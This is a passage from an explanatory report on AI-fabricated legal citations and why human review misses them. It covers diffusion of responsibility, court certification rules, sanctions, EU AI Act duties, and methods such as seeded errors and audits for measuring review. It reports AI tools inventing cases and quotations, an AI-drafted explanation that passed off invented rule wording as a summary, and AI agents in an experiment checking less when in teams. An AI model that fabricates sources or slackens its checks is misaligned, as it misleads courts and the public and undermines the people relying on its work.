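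Local counsel is nominally a checkpoint because he can refuse to file. But if a brief arrives an hour before the deadline, he has time to look up only about 12 citations. Unless he can point to a specific error, refusing would mean risking the client's case on a suspicion. The obvious remedy is an earlier internal deadline based on the number of citations. A brief with 40 citations would have to arrive at least three and a half hours before filing, and much earlier if local counsel is also going to read the cases.

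The Sullivan & Cromwell motion was an emergency too, so haste may have contributed. But the experiments on time pressure and reliance on AI gave mixed results, and deadlines cannot explain all of these failures. South Africa's draft went to Cabinet 16 days before publication, and Sullivan & Cromwell had a week after filing to find its own errors but apparently did not look until its opponents complained.

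### When each reviewer relies on another

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11. Her written record of the reasons cited a 2024 appeal decision, *R v J*, three times. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the record in October, and both sides soon agreed that *R v J* does not exist.

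The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had attributed to *R v J* were not in that decision either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). They still dismissed the boy's challenge, because they had examined the disputed principles for themselves and rejected his lawyers' criticisms. They did not explain where the false case came from, and their judgment does not mention AI.

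It is also unclear what the Chief Crown Prosecutor read before confirming the decision. A second signature protects against a false citation only if the second signer looks up the citation, and that person has an obvious reason to think somebody already has.

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), a junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons used AI to draft a letter to the High Court that misquoted the insolvency rules. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* reports that a senior associate and a partner both approved the letter without looking up the rule. When the court questioned the quotation, the junior also used AI to draft the explanation, which described the invented wording as a "summary conclusion" of several rules. According to Solicitor News, the senior associate admitted she had not checked the drafts carefully enough, while the partner had little involvement.

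In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), a study of shared responsibility, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms and played a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

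Suppose that five reviewers each behave like the students in the larger group, and act independently. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%

which is no better than one person who feels solely responsible. The four extra reviewers take up time and add nothing.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient, which is closer to reviewing a reference list than responding to an emergency over an intercom is. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses on children's wards. The second nurse almost never checked independently, usually because the first had already told them what the answer should be, and the researchers found no clear link between the required double-checks and fewer errors. The AI agents in the sepsis experiment also checked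 less in teams. None of these studies involved people checking citations, but together they make it likely that a second reviewer adds little without a separate task.

A false citation may also become more convincing as it spreads. In another CPS case, an appeal against extradition to Romania, two invented cases passed from one court document into another. The barrister Matthew Lee, quoted in Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, warned that later readers may assume somebody has checked a source because they have seen it more than once.

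### When somebody notices but the work continues

In the extradition case, somebody on the prosecution's side did notice. The judgment, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, sets out the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | The CPS files a document that cites two nonexistent cases |
| 12 June 2025 | Junior counsel, an outside barrister working for the prosecution, repeats them in a second document |
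| Shortly before 3 February 2026 | Junior counsel cannot find the cases and tells the CPS |
| 2 February 2026 | Junior and leading counsel complete a new written argument that omits the cases without explaining why |
| 3 February 2026 | The other side's lawyers, who cannot find the cases either, write to the CPS |
| 3 March 2026 | The CPS tells the court that its counsel had not noticed the problem |
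| 9 June 2026 | The CPS corrects that statement and apologises again |

Junior counsel's query kept the false cases out of the next document but did not lead anyone to withdraw the two already before the court. The court heard about the problem only after the other side raised it. Even then, the CPS's first full explanation left out the one internal check that had worked. The judgment does not explain why the query went no further, and the other side wrote soon afterwards, so the CPS might otherwise have told the court itself. But a query only raises a concern, and somebody with more authority could leave it unanswered.

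Two studies of nurses tested whether subordinates refuse a bad instruction. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on a medicine's label. Twenty-one were about to give it when a researcher intervened. Rank and Jacobson (1977) tried a similar test in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, but used a drug the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the overdose.

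The samples are tiny, and attitudes to authority changed between the two experiments, but the results still suggest that people are more willing to refuse when they understand the problem and can ask somebody about it. A junior official who has searched three databases for a reference and not found it is in a much stronger position to refuse than one who vaguely feels that it looks odd.

Seniority can't be the whole explanation, though. At Pinsent Masons, the junior made the error and the seniors approved it. There is no public evidence that a junior at Sullivan & Cromwell or in the South African department raised a concern that a superior ignored.

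### Review time and rewards for output

Careful review takes staff time. If an organisation adopts AI to save drafting time and shortens its schedules to match, reviewers may get more text to check and no extra hours. This seems a likely cause of many failures, but it remains a guess because nobody has published the time budget for any of the documents in this section.

Incentives are easier to reason about. Under the halt formula, an organisation that would lose $10,000 from a false citation and spends $10 on a check should stop whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.1%. But an employee who decides whether to stop does not bear the same costs. If the employee bears the full cost of the delay but only a share *s* of the loss, their threshold becomes

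p > c/(sL)

If *s* is 5%, that is 2%. Even a diligent, honest employee will release citations twenty times more likely to be false than the organisation wants.

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. An organisation can easily count the pages its staff write and the deadlines they meet, but it can hardly see the false citations they prevent.

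Boies Schiller, the opposing firm in the Sullivan & Cromwell case, is a suggestive example. Lat notes in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that the firm had filed AI errors of its own the year before, and later missed some in a document by lawyers working on the same side. Yet it caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors. Finding a false case in an opponent's brief helps the client, but finding one in a colleague's brief delays the filing and embarrasses the colleague. Three incidents prove little, especially as different lawyers at the firm may have been involved.

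An organisation can put one reviewer in the opponent's position by asking them to find reasons not to release the document and crediting them for confirmed errors. It can also budget review time from the start of the project, so that nobody has to ask for it on the last day.

### Workplaces where anyone may stop the line

Some industries give every worker the authority to stop production. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation.

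Shook (2010), a former Toyota manager, describes in *How to Change a Culture* how the company brought this system to a California factory that it ran jointly with General Motors from 1984. When GM managers asked whether Toyota would really give workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that workers would have an obligation to do so. Most of the workers had worked at the same factory under GM, when its quality was among GM's worst, and within about a year its quality was GM's best. Toyota changed many other things at the same time, so the system accounts for only part of the improvement. Shook also helped to set up the project, so he is not an independent source.

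Airline crews use their power to stop much less often. Airlines set conditions, such as speed and rate of descent, that a plane must meet by a certain height on its approach. If the plane does not meet them, the crew must abandon the landing and go around for another attempt. This fixed rule is a stop condition in the strict sense, and it is applied by trained professionals whose own lives are at risk. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that crews went around in only about 3% of the cases where the rule required it.

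The difference is most likely due to how much trouble a stop causes the person who makes it. Pulling Toyota's cord brings help within seconds and usually does not stop the line. Going around uses fuel, delays passengers and carries some risk, and most planes that continue a poor approach land safely. Every safe landing makes the rule seem less necessary. A reviewer who has let a few unverified citations through and received no complaints is in much the same position as those crews.

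In a drafting workflow, a reviewer should be able to halt a single claim with one click, without writing a justification, and a named colleague should respond quickly. Stopping the whole document can be a later, joint decision. The right to halt a claim also has to bind senior people. A partner who releases a claim that a junior has halted should have to record the reason and the passage that supports it.

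Managers should be suspicious if nobody ever uses the right to halt a document. If an organisation produces 200 documents a year, 5% of them contain a false source and reviewers find half of these, it should see about five halts a year. The chance of seeing none is less than 1%.

### Individual lapses or a faulty system

Many of the people involved blamed individuals. In its March 2026 letter about the extradition case, the CPS described an isolated incident in which a reviewing lawyer had failed to check a document. Managers checked 78 of the lawyer's other cases, found no similar errors and concluded that the risk of another was low. Lat called the Sullivan & Cromwell errors "clearly the handiwork of an associate", although Dietderich had blamed only himself. A Delaware Chancery Court judge fined a Richards Layton & Finger lawyer $2,500 over AI errors in a filing and decided not to penalise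 the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

This reading has some merit. Sullivan & Cromwell's rules were clear, and somebody broke them. If its lawyers follow those rules in nearly every filing, a single failure in a large firm may be due more to one person's mistake than to a problem with the firm. A firm that blames its system for every lapse also gives its staff less reason to be careful.

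The two readings predict different things, which an organisation could check:

| Evidence | If individuals are the problem | If the system is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the errors | A few people make most of them | Errors are spread across the staff |
| Older documents that caused no trouble | Somebody checked nearly all of them | Many went out unchecked as well |
| Known mistakes planted in drafts | Most reviewers catch them | Most reviewers miss them |
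| What happens after discipline or retraining | The errors stop | Other people make them |

The CPS's review of 78 cases is limited evidence on the first row, because a clean result is compatible with errors in up to about 4% of that lawyer's cases and gives no information about other lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October, and The Global Legal Post cites a database with 1,334 worldwide. These counts show that the problem extends well beyond a few careless people, but not what share of lawyers or filings it affects.

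The third row supports the system explanation. When researchers gave 20 physicians four faulty messages, only one physician corrected all four. A test that 19 out of 20 people fail requires more attention than people ordinarily give, and replacing any one of them would make little difference. The Californian car factory also supports this explanation, since its quality improved with largely the same workers.

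The evidence in the fourth row also suggests a fault in the system, though less strongly. The prosecutor in the boy's case relied on *R v J* on 21 April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS had called the risk of recurrence low. By then the CPS had reminded its extradition lawyers of their duties and circulated the lessons more widely. But the CPS handles so many cases that two known failures could still be unrelated slips, and nobody has established that AI caused the second.

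No organisation in these cases has published evidence on the second row, which would probably be the most revealing. One person's lapse can explain how a false citation gets into a draft, but everyone else who handles the document has to miss it before it reaches a court or the public. Sullivan & Cromwell could take 100 earlier filings in which nobody found an error and find out whether anyone had opened the cited cases. If usually no one had, the April motion was unusual only in that its citations were later checked.

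## Who must verify and sign: courts, publishers and regulators

Under their own rules, most courts, publishers and regulators hold the person who signs or publishes a document responsible for any false source in it, and they check nothing before its release. Some research conferences now search for fabricated references before publishing, and some lawyers want courts to do the same.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

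Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document in a US federal civil case, or a person who does so without a lawyer, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The certification also applies when a lawyer later relies on the document, so someone who discovers that a brief cites a false case cannot keep using that brief in court.

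In *Opinion and Order*, a February 2026 ruling from the federal court in Manhattan, Judge Failla followed an appeals court in holding that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite. When the judge, rather than the other side, raises a violation, courts differ on how much fault they must find before imposing a penalty. Failla had to find bad faith, but in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026, the judge fined two lawyers for carelessness alone.

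The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, applied its model ethics rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion is advisory because each state enforces its own rules. Law360's *ABA's 1st Generative AI Opinion Points Attys To Ethical Duties* quotes the opinion's main demand, that lawyers review AI output before filing it and correct errors, including the omission of a binding precedent. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* reports that partners and managers must also set clear policies on AI and supervise their staff.

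### Four signatures in Withers v. City of Aberdeen

A dispute over legal fees in Mississippi shows that a signature may mean little in practice. The City's lawyers cited four nonexistent cases, and the lawyers for its opponent, Withers, cited two. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this when she could not find the cases. In December 2025 she summoned all four lawyers and told them to bring copies (Aycock, 2025).

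On each side a lawyer from another state had drafted the documents, and a local lawyer's signature appeared beside theirs.

| Lawyer | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Withers's lead lawyer | Drafted a brief with an AI program and did not check the cases | $2,500 fine, two-year bar from the court, compulsory course on AI and ethics |
| Withers's local lawyer | Discussed the drafts but did not look up the cases | $1,000 fine |
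| The City's lead lawyer | Relied on an AI research tool that, the judge found, was not designed to cover Mississippi law | $3,500 fine, two-year bar from the court |
| The City's local lawyer | Let his colleague add his signature to documents he had not read | $1,000 fine |

Aycock also removed all four from the case and referred them to their professional bodies. The City's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output. She argued that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock quoted another judge who had called the same defence "a stroke of pure luck", and gave her no credit for it.

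The clients suffered too. The judge cancelled a trial set for March 2026, and both sides had 60 days to find new lawyers.

### Certificates and disclosure

The Fifth Circuit considered a rule that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. As Elrod recounts in the *Fletcher* decision, the court received 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accuracy. The judges did not adopt the rule and posted a reminder on the court's website.

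Florida's Supreme Court, by contrast, now requires anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 June 2026, and judges can penalise both lawyers and people representing themselves, Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports.

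Other courts ask about AI specifically. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) mentions a January 2026 order from a Florida trial court that requires an AI certification on every pleading and motion. A rule like Florida's statewide one is probably safer than an AI certification, because a person can honestly give the wrong answer about whether AI was used. In *Withers*, for example, neither local lawyer knew that a colleague had used AI.

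Several federal judges have standing orders. Yeary (2026) lists one from Judge Cronan in New York, who requires a detailed description of the steps taken to verify every authority. Such a description is harder to sign without thinking than a one-line promise. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit asked the lawyer for similar details after the event. She described no steps, and the judges concluded that she had taken none.

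The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma (2026) also rules out relying on software alone. Under its guideline, a reasonable inquiry "requires human verification of cited authority". A lawyer who files in this court therefore cannot skip the references an automatic checker has passed, even if the checker is good enough that the halt formula would allow it.

All these certificates are still promises. A lawyer who has opened none of the cited cases can sign one as easily as the filing itself, which already carries an implied certification under Rule 11.

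### Links to cited cases, or copies of them

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, has proposed requiring lawyers to link every decision, statute and regulation they cite to a reputable legal database, which would be harder to do without looking anything up. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that several judges were waiting to see how an Illinois court system's version worked. The proposal has exceptions, including one for people representing themselves, so it would not cover some fabricated citations.

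According to the National Law Review, a 2020 order in New York's Commercial Division lets courts require links to the authorities that a filing cites. Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, goes further and proposes that lawyers submit copies of the cited cases so that software can screen them on arrival.

Copies would allow a better check than links. In *Fletcher*, nearly all the false quotations were attributed to real decisions, so links to those decisions would have worked. With the text of the decisions, a program could have searched for each quotation and found it missing. Neither method would show whether a real case supports the argument, but both would help a judge find out faster.

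Lawyers disagree about whether requiring hyperlinks to cited cases is worthwhile. In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, the ethics specialist Tyler Maulsby questions whether the rule would reduce fake citations or simply burden overworked lawyers. The burden should fall mainly on lawyers who have not opened the case, since those who have only need to copy its address.

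### From a warning to losing the case

Penalties vary enormously, and the number of false citations explains only part of the difference.

| Case | False material | What the lawyers did next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, Oregon | Two fake cases | Admitted the problem promptly and took remedial steps | The court was satisfied |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | 16 false quotations and five other misstatements | Blamed public databases and admitted using AI only when asked directly | $2,500 fine |
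| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | 15 fake cases and eight false quotations | Removed the false material and refiled without explaining it | About $110,000 in fines and fees, claims dismissed |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York | 14 fake cases among 60 in the first brief | Filed more false citations after warnings | Default judgment against the client |

The judges in *Fletcher* searched the databases that the lawyer had blamed and found none of the quotations. Judge Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility.

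According to Law & Crime, Oregon's appeals court charges $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or misstatement of the law. Fifteen false citations and eight false quotations come to $15,500, the fine that NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports. Under the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority*, a lawyer can also be penalised for citing a real case that is not reasonably related to the point, because the court treats it as fabricated authority.

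The other $94,704 was for the opponents' legal costs. Reason's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) reprints the judge's reasons for charging 15% of it, $14,205.66, to the local lawyer. That lawyer told OregonLive.com that he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. But he had promised the court that he would take a meaningful part in the case. He reviewed nothing, even though the judge had already warned him to help his colleague follow the rules and he had "serious concerns" about that colleague.

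The judge added that local lawyers do not ordinarily have to verify a colleague's citations. The local lawyers in *Withers* had to because their signatures were on the documents. In the Delaware case described earlier, the local lawyer took responsibility and paid nothing, so a lawyer in this position cannot easily predict the outcome.

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* did have a checking procedure. He told Failla that he had lost access to a major legal database, found cases through Google and put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, although he could have used the databases at a law library. His response, filed after another defendant's lawyer exposed the errors, attributed a false quotation to a real case, and a later brief cited a nonexistent one.

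Before ending a case as a penalty, a judge in that court considers whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, whom the conduct harmed, whether it was part of a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected it and whether it is likely to recur. Failla found against the lawyer on every point. His client lost the case by default, because the law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do. Failla also rejected his lack of access as an excuse, writing that if he could not verify a citation, "he should not have cited it". By that reasoning, a check that cannot reach a source should fail closed, meaning the citation is left out.

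Courts can sanction firms as well as individual lawyers. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Chicago case in which a judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500. An Alabama judge suspended another lawyer from practising in the court for three months. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026.

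### What the other side has to check

A lawyer has an obvious reason to look for false cases in an opponent's brief, but neither side in *Withers* told the judge about the other's. Courts increasingly expect them to. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes three cases:

- In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had apparently noticed nothing until the court raised the matter.
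- In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's cases. It imposed no penalty, since his own citations were real.
- In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. When her client later appealed because the order relied on fake cases, the appeals court held that he had forfeited the point.

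The third lawyer not only missed an opponent's error but put the false cases before the court herself. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, sees a "slippery slope" in penalising lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Expecting lawyers to check an opponent's filings may also be unfair, because their clients may have to pay for hours of checking that the opponent should have done.

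Refusing or awarding fees seems a reasonable compromise. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer who reported the errors had emailed a list of them two days after the brief arrived, and Failla allowed him to apply for his fees. But this safeguard works only after filing and only if there is an opponent, so it offers little protection when a judge rules *ex parte*, as Sullivan & Cromwell's motion requested.

### Conferences and preprint archives

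Research conferences are in a stronger position than courts because they can decline to publish. ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, ran an automatic reference checker on submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without completing their review, and reported a significant false-positive rate for the checker.

A little arithmetic shows why confirmation matters. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound references, a paper with 50 sound references has a

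1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject nearly everyone. At 10,000 papers, the checker would raise about 25,000 false flags, which would take more than 2,000 hours to clear at five minutes each.

ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics, checked papers after accepting them. Checking at this stage leaves far fewer references to examine, and authors have a strong incentive to answer questions quickly. But by then reviewers have spent time on papers that the organisers may have to remove.

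arXiv, the preprint archive, relies more on punishment. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in 2026 that authors would lose the right to post for a year if a paper contained undeniable evidence that nobody had checked the AI's output. Invented references are one example. After the year is up, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

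Every listed author is responsible for the whole paper, including those who never saw the reference list. The local lawyers in *Withers* were in a similar position. Co-authors and local lawyers should both ask for the claim record before they agree to put their names on a document.

The high standard of proof protects authors who make typing errors, but it probably lets many fabrications through. The audits described earlier suggest that an affected paper usually contains only a few fabrications, which a moderator skimming the list could easily miss.

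### What EU law asks of a publisher

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

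If the council with the school breakfast briefing were in the EU, it could therefore either label the briefing or have somebody review it and take responsibility for it. National authorities enforce the rule only after publication, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides whether to fine public bodies.

The Act does not define human review, and the exception does not mention sources. An editor who corrected the briefing's grammar but never opened the breakfast trial might still claim to have reviewed the briefing. The first draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, asked organisations relying on the exception to record who held editorial responsibility, how they organised the review, and which version they approved and when. A workflow with a claim record and a named sign-off would already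 produce most of this information.

Article 14 concerns human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help judges research and interpret the law. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone may not help much.

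Most drafting tools, including those that lawyers use to write briefs, are not high-risk under the Act. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 50 matters more for now to most organisations that publish AI-drafted text.

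### Penalties afterwards or checks beforehand

The best argument for relying on penalties is that they cover every kind of error. A judge can punish a misread case, a missing precedent or a false quotation, while a filing system can test only what software can detect. Penalties also leave careful people free to work as they like, and nobody has to clear thousands of false alarms. The Fifth Circuit relied on this kind of reasoning when it decided that its existing rules were enough.

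It is less clear whether penalties deter people. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases involving AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, more than twice the 2025 monthly average. Lawyers were probably using AI more too, so the rate per AI-drafted brief could have fallen. But some lawyers did not learn. Withers's lead lawyer apologised to Aycock in January 2026, then filed two documents with invented authorities in another court in March. The lawyer in *Fletcher* filed her brief about three months after a judge in another case had found her reckless and warned her.

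The halt formula suggests why a fine may not be enough. Suppose the penalty for a false citation is S, and the chance that somebody notices it is q. For a lawyer who thinks only about the penalty, a check that costs c is worthwhile if

p × q × S > c

If a citation has a 2% chance of being false and costs $10 to check, Oregon's $500 rate makes checking worthwhile only if a false citation is certain to be noticed. If the whole $110,000 in *Couvrette* is spread over the 23 false items, S is about $4,800, and checking is worthwhile once the chance of discovery, q, exceeds about 10%. Damage to a lawyer's reputation would lower that threshold further. Closer scrutiny by opponents also strengthens the case for checking because it raises q.

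Even a penalty that deters most people does not help the people harmed by the remaining errors. The fines in *Withers* totalled $8,000 and did not restore the trial date for either client. The National Law Review makes the best case for acting earlier, arguing that compulsory links would turn Rule 11 into "a front-end control" that keeps nonexistent cases out of the record. Lawyers already have to look up their citations, so the extra work is small.

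Checks before acceptance are clearly better than later penalties for establishing whether a source exists. Courts could refuse a filing until every cited case has a working link or an attached copy, and clerks could make exceptions for very recent decisions and for people without lawyers. Publishers could hold a paper until its authors have accounted for each missing reference. A person still has to judge whether a source supports a claim, and the threat of a penalty is probably the best incentive a court or publisher can offer for doing so.

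## Measuring whether review works and correcting released errors

An organisation can easily count the documents its reviewers approve and the staff who complete their training, but neither count measures how many errors get past review. A reviewer who opens every source and one who opens none can both approve 200 documents a year. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all finished an AI course, yet faulty advice still lowered their scores. Reviewers' accounts of their work are not much more reliable. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, the self-reported verification rate was 86.7%, although many respondents admitted pasting in references unchecked.

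Some AI tools record little more than approvals. Hundreds of American police departments use Axon's Draft One, which transcribes body camera audio and writes a report for the officer to edit and sign. The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that Draft One's logs recorded when an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement that they had reviewed it, but not whether the officer had changed a word. The original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so a police chief could not tell whether an officer had edited the draft carefully or not at all.

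### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake planted in a draft to test whether reviewers catch it. Suppose the council plants 20 in its briefings over several months and the reviewers find 13. Their detection rate is 65%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The reviewers might be missing more than half of such errors or fewer than a fifth. If they found 65 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 55% and 74%.

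The result also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. If the reviewers found 26 genuine errors in the same briefings and caught them at the same 65% rate, there were about 40 in total and the reviewers missed about 14. Using the two ends of the interval gives a range of 6 to 34 missed errors.

The test should also count the sound statements that reviewers reject, so that rejecting everything does not earn a perfect score.

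### Comparing two reviewers

If two people check the same draft separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of what both missed. Say the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, so that together they have found 16. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests that the first catches about 60% of all errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the draft contained

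12 × 10 / 6 = 20

errors, and about 4 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The method assumes that errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second to find than any others. Suppose the draft also omits ten important studies, and neither reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, but the draft would have 30 errors, 14 of them undetected. Since some errors are hard for anyone to see, the estimate is usually too low.

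The estimate can also be far too high if the reviewers have different tasks. When one checks the sources and the other compares the draft with the request, their lists will barely overlap, however thorough they are. Chance also affects the estimate when the lists are this short. If the reviewers had 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 7 remaining errors, and if they had 7 in common, it would be 2.

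### Auditing released documents

An auditor can also draw a random sample of citations from documents that the organisation has already released. Even if a sample of 60 contains no errors, the true error rate could be about 5%, because at that rate a sample of 60 would still have no errors about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

An organisation that releases 1,000 citations a year could therefore have nearly 50 false ones among them. Lowering the limit to 1% would require checking about 300 citations without finding an error, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The auditor can also miss errors, and one who catches only 60% of them could find none in 60 citations even if the true rate were 8%. The sample should cover many documents because false citations cluster, so 60 citations from two reports are weak evidence about the rest.

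An audit measures the errors that reach readers, which the other two methods can only estimate. But a good result may be due to accurate drafts rather than the reviewers, so an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes still needs seeded errors.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener straight away whether they caught it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The target was to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

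Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 planted threats each, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The researchers consider this enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. An organisation that plants two errors per document would need more than 100 documents per reviewer to reach that number. Most organisations can therefore use planted errors to measure a team's performance, but should not use them to rank its members.

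The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored higher on planted threats were more likely to catch the real items, so the scores are useful. But they overstated performance, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items. Part of the reason may be that some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six looked artificial, and that screeners more easily spotted threats at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. The effect was small. Without those images, the miss rate at the airport they studied would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

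### Whether planted errors make people more careful

Planted errors might also counter the low-prevalence effect by making errors seem less rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among Ls in a long series of pictures, only 10% of which contained a T. In some blocks they added 50 pictures that contained a T and, after the students answered, showed them where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the original pictures, with almost no increase in false alarms. But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the added pictures. Planting only invented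 cases in legal briefs might therefore train reviewers to look for invented cases but do little to help them catch overstated findings.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* reports that planted cases were no better than a second screener. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce missed targets with seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

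The kind of feedback may matter. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, telling people after every picture whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because they kept hearing that nothing was there. A drafting workflow should probably show reviewers the seeded errors they missed, without telling them they were right each time they accept a sound citation. All of this evidence comes from experiments in which people searched pictures, and nobody appears to have tested whether seeded errors make people check citations more carefully.

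### Squirrels in police reports

Draft One has an optional setting that inserts absurd sentences into police reports. Examples in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) include a game of rock-paper-scissors that decides a suspect's fate and an international spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. The officer cannot submit or copy the report until the sentences are gone.

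This shows that the officer has at least skimmed the report, but it hardly shows that they would notice a plausible error. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One on a past case in Australia. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body camera footage she said there had been no threats. An officer could delete every obvious error, such as a mention of a squirrel, and still sign a report containing that false statement.

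The log entries that Axon's guide lists do not include the number of planted sentences an officer missed at first. The setting that plants them therefore works as a stop condition but gives the department no detection rate. A more useful test would reverse a statement or change a time and record whether the officer corrected it.

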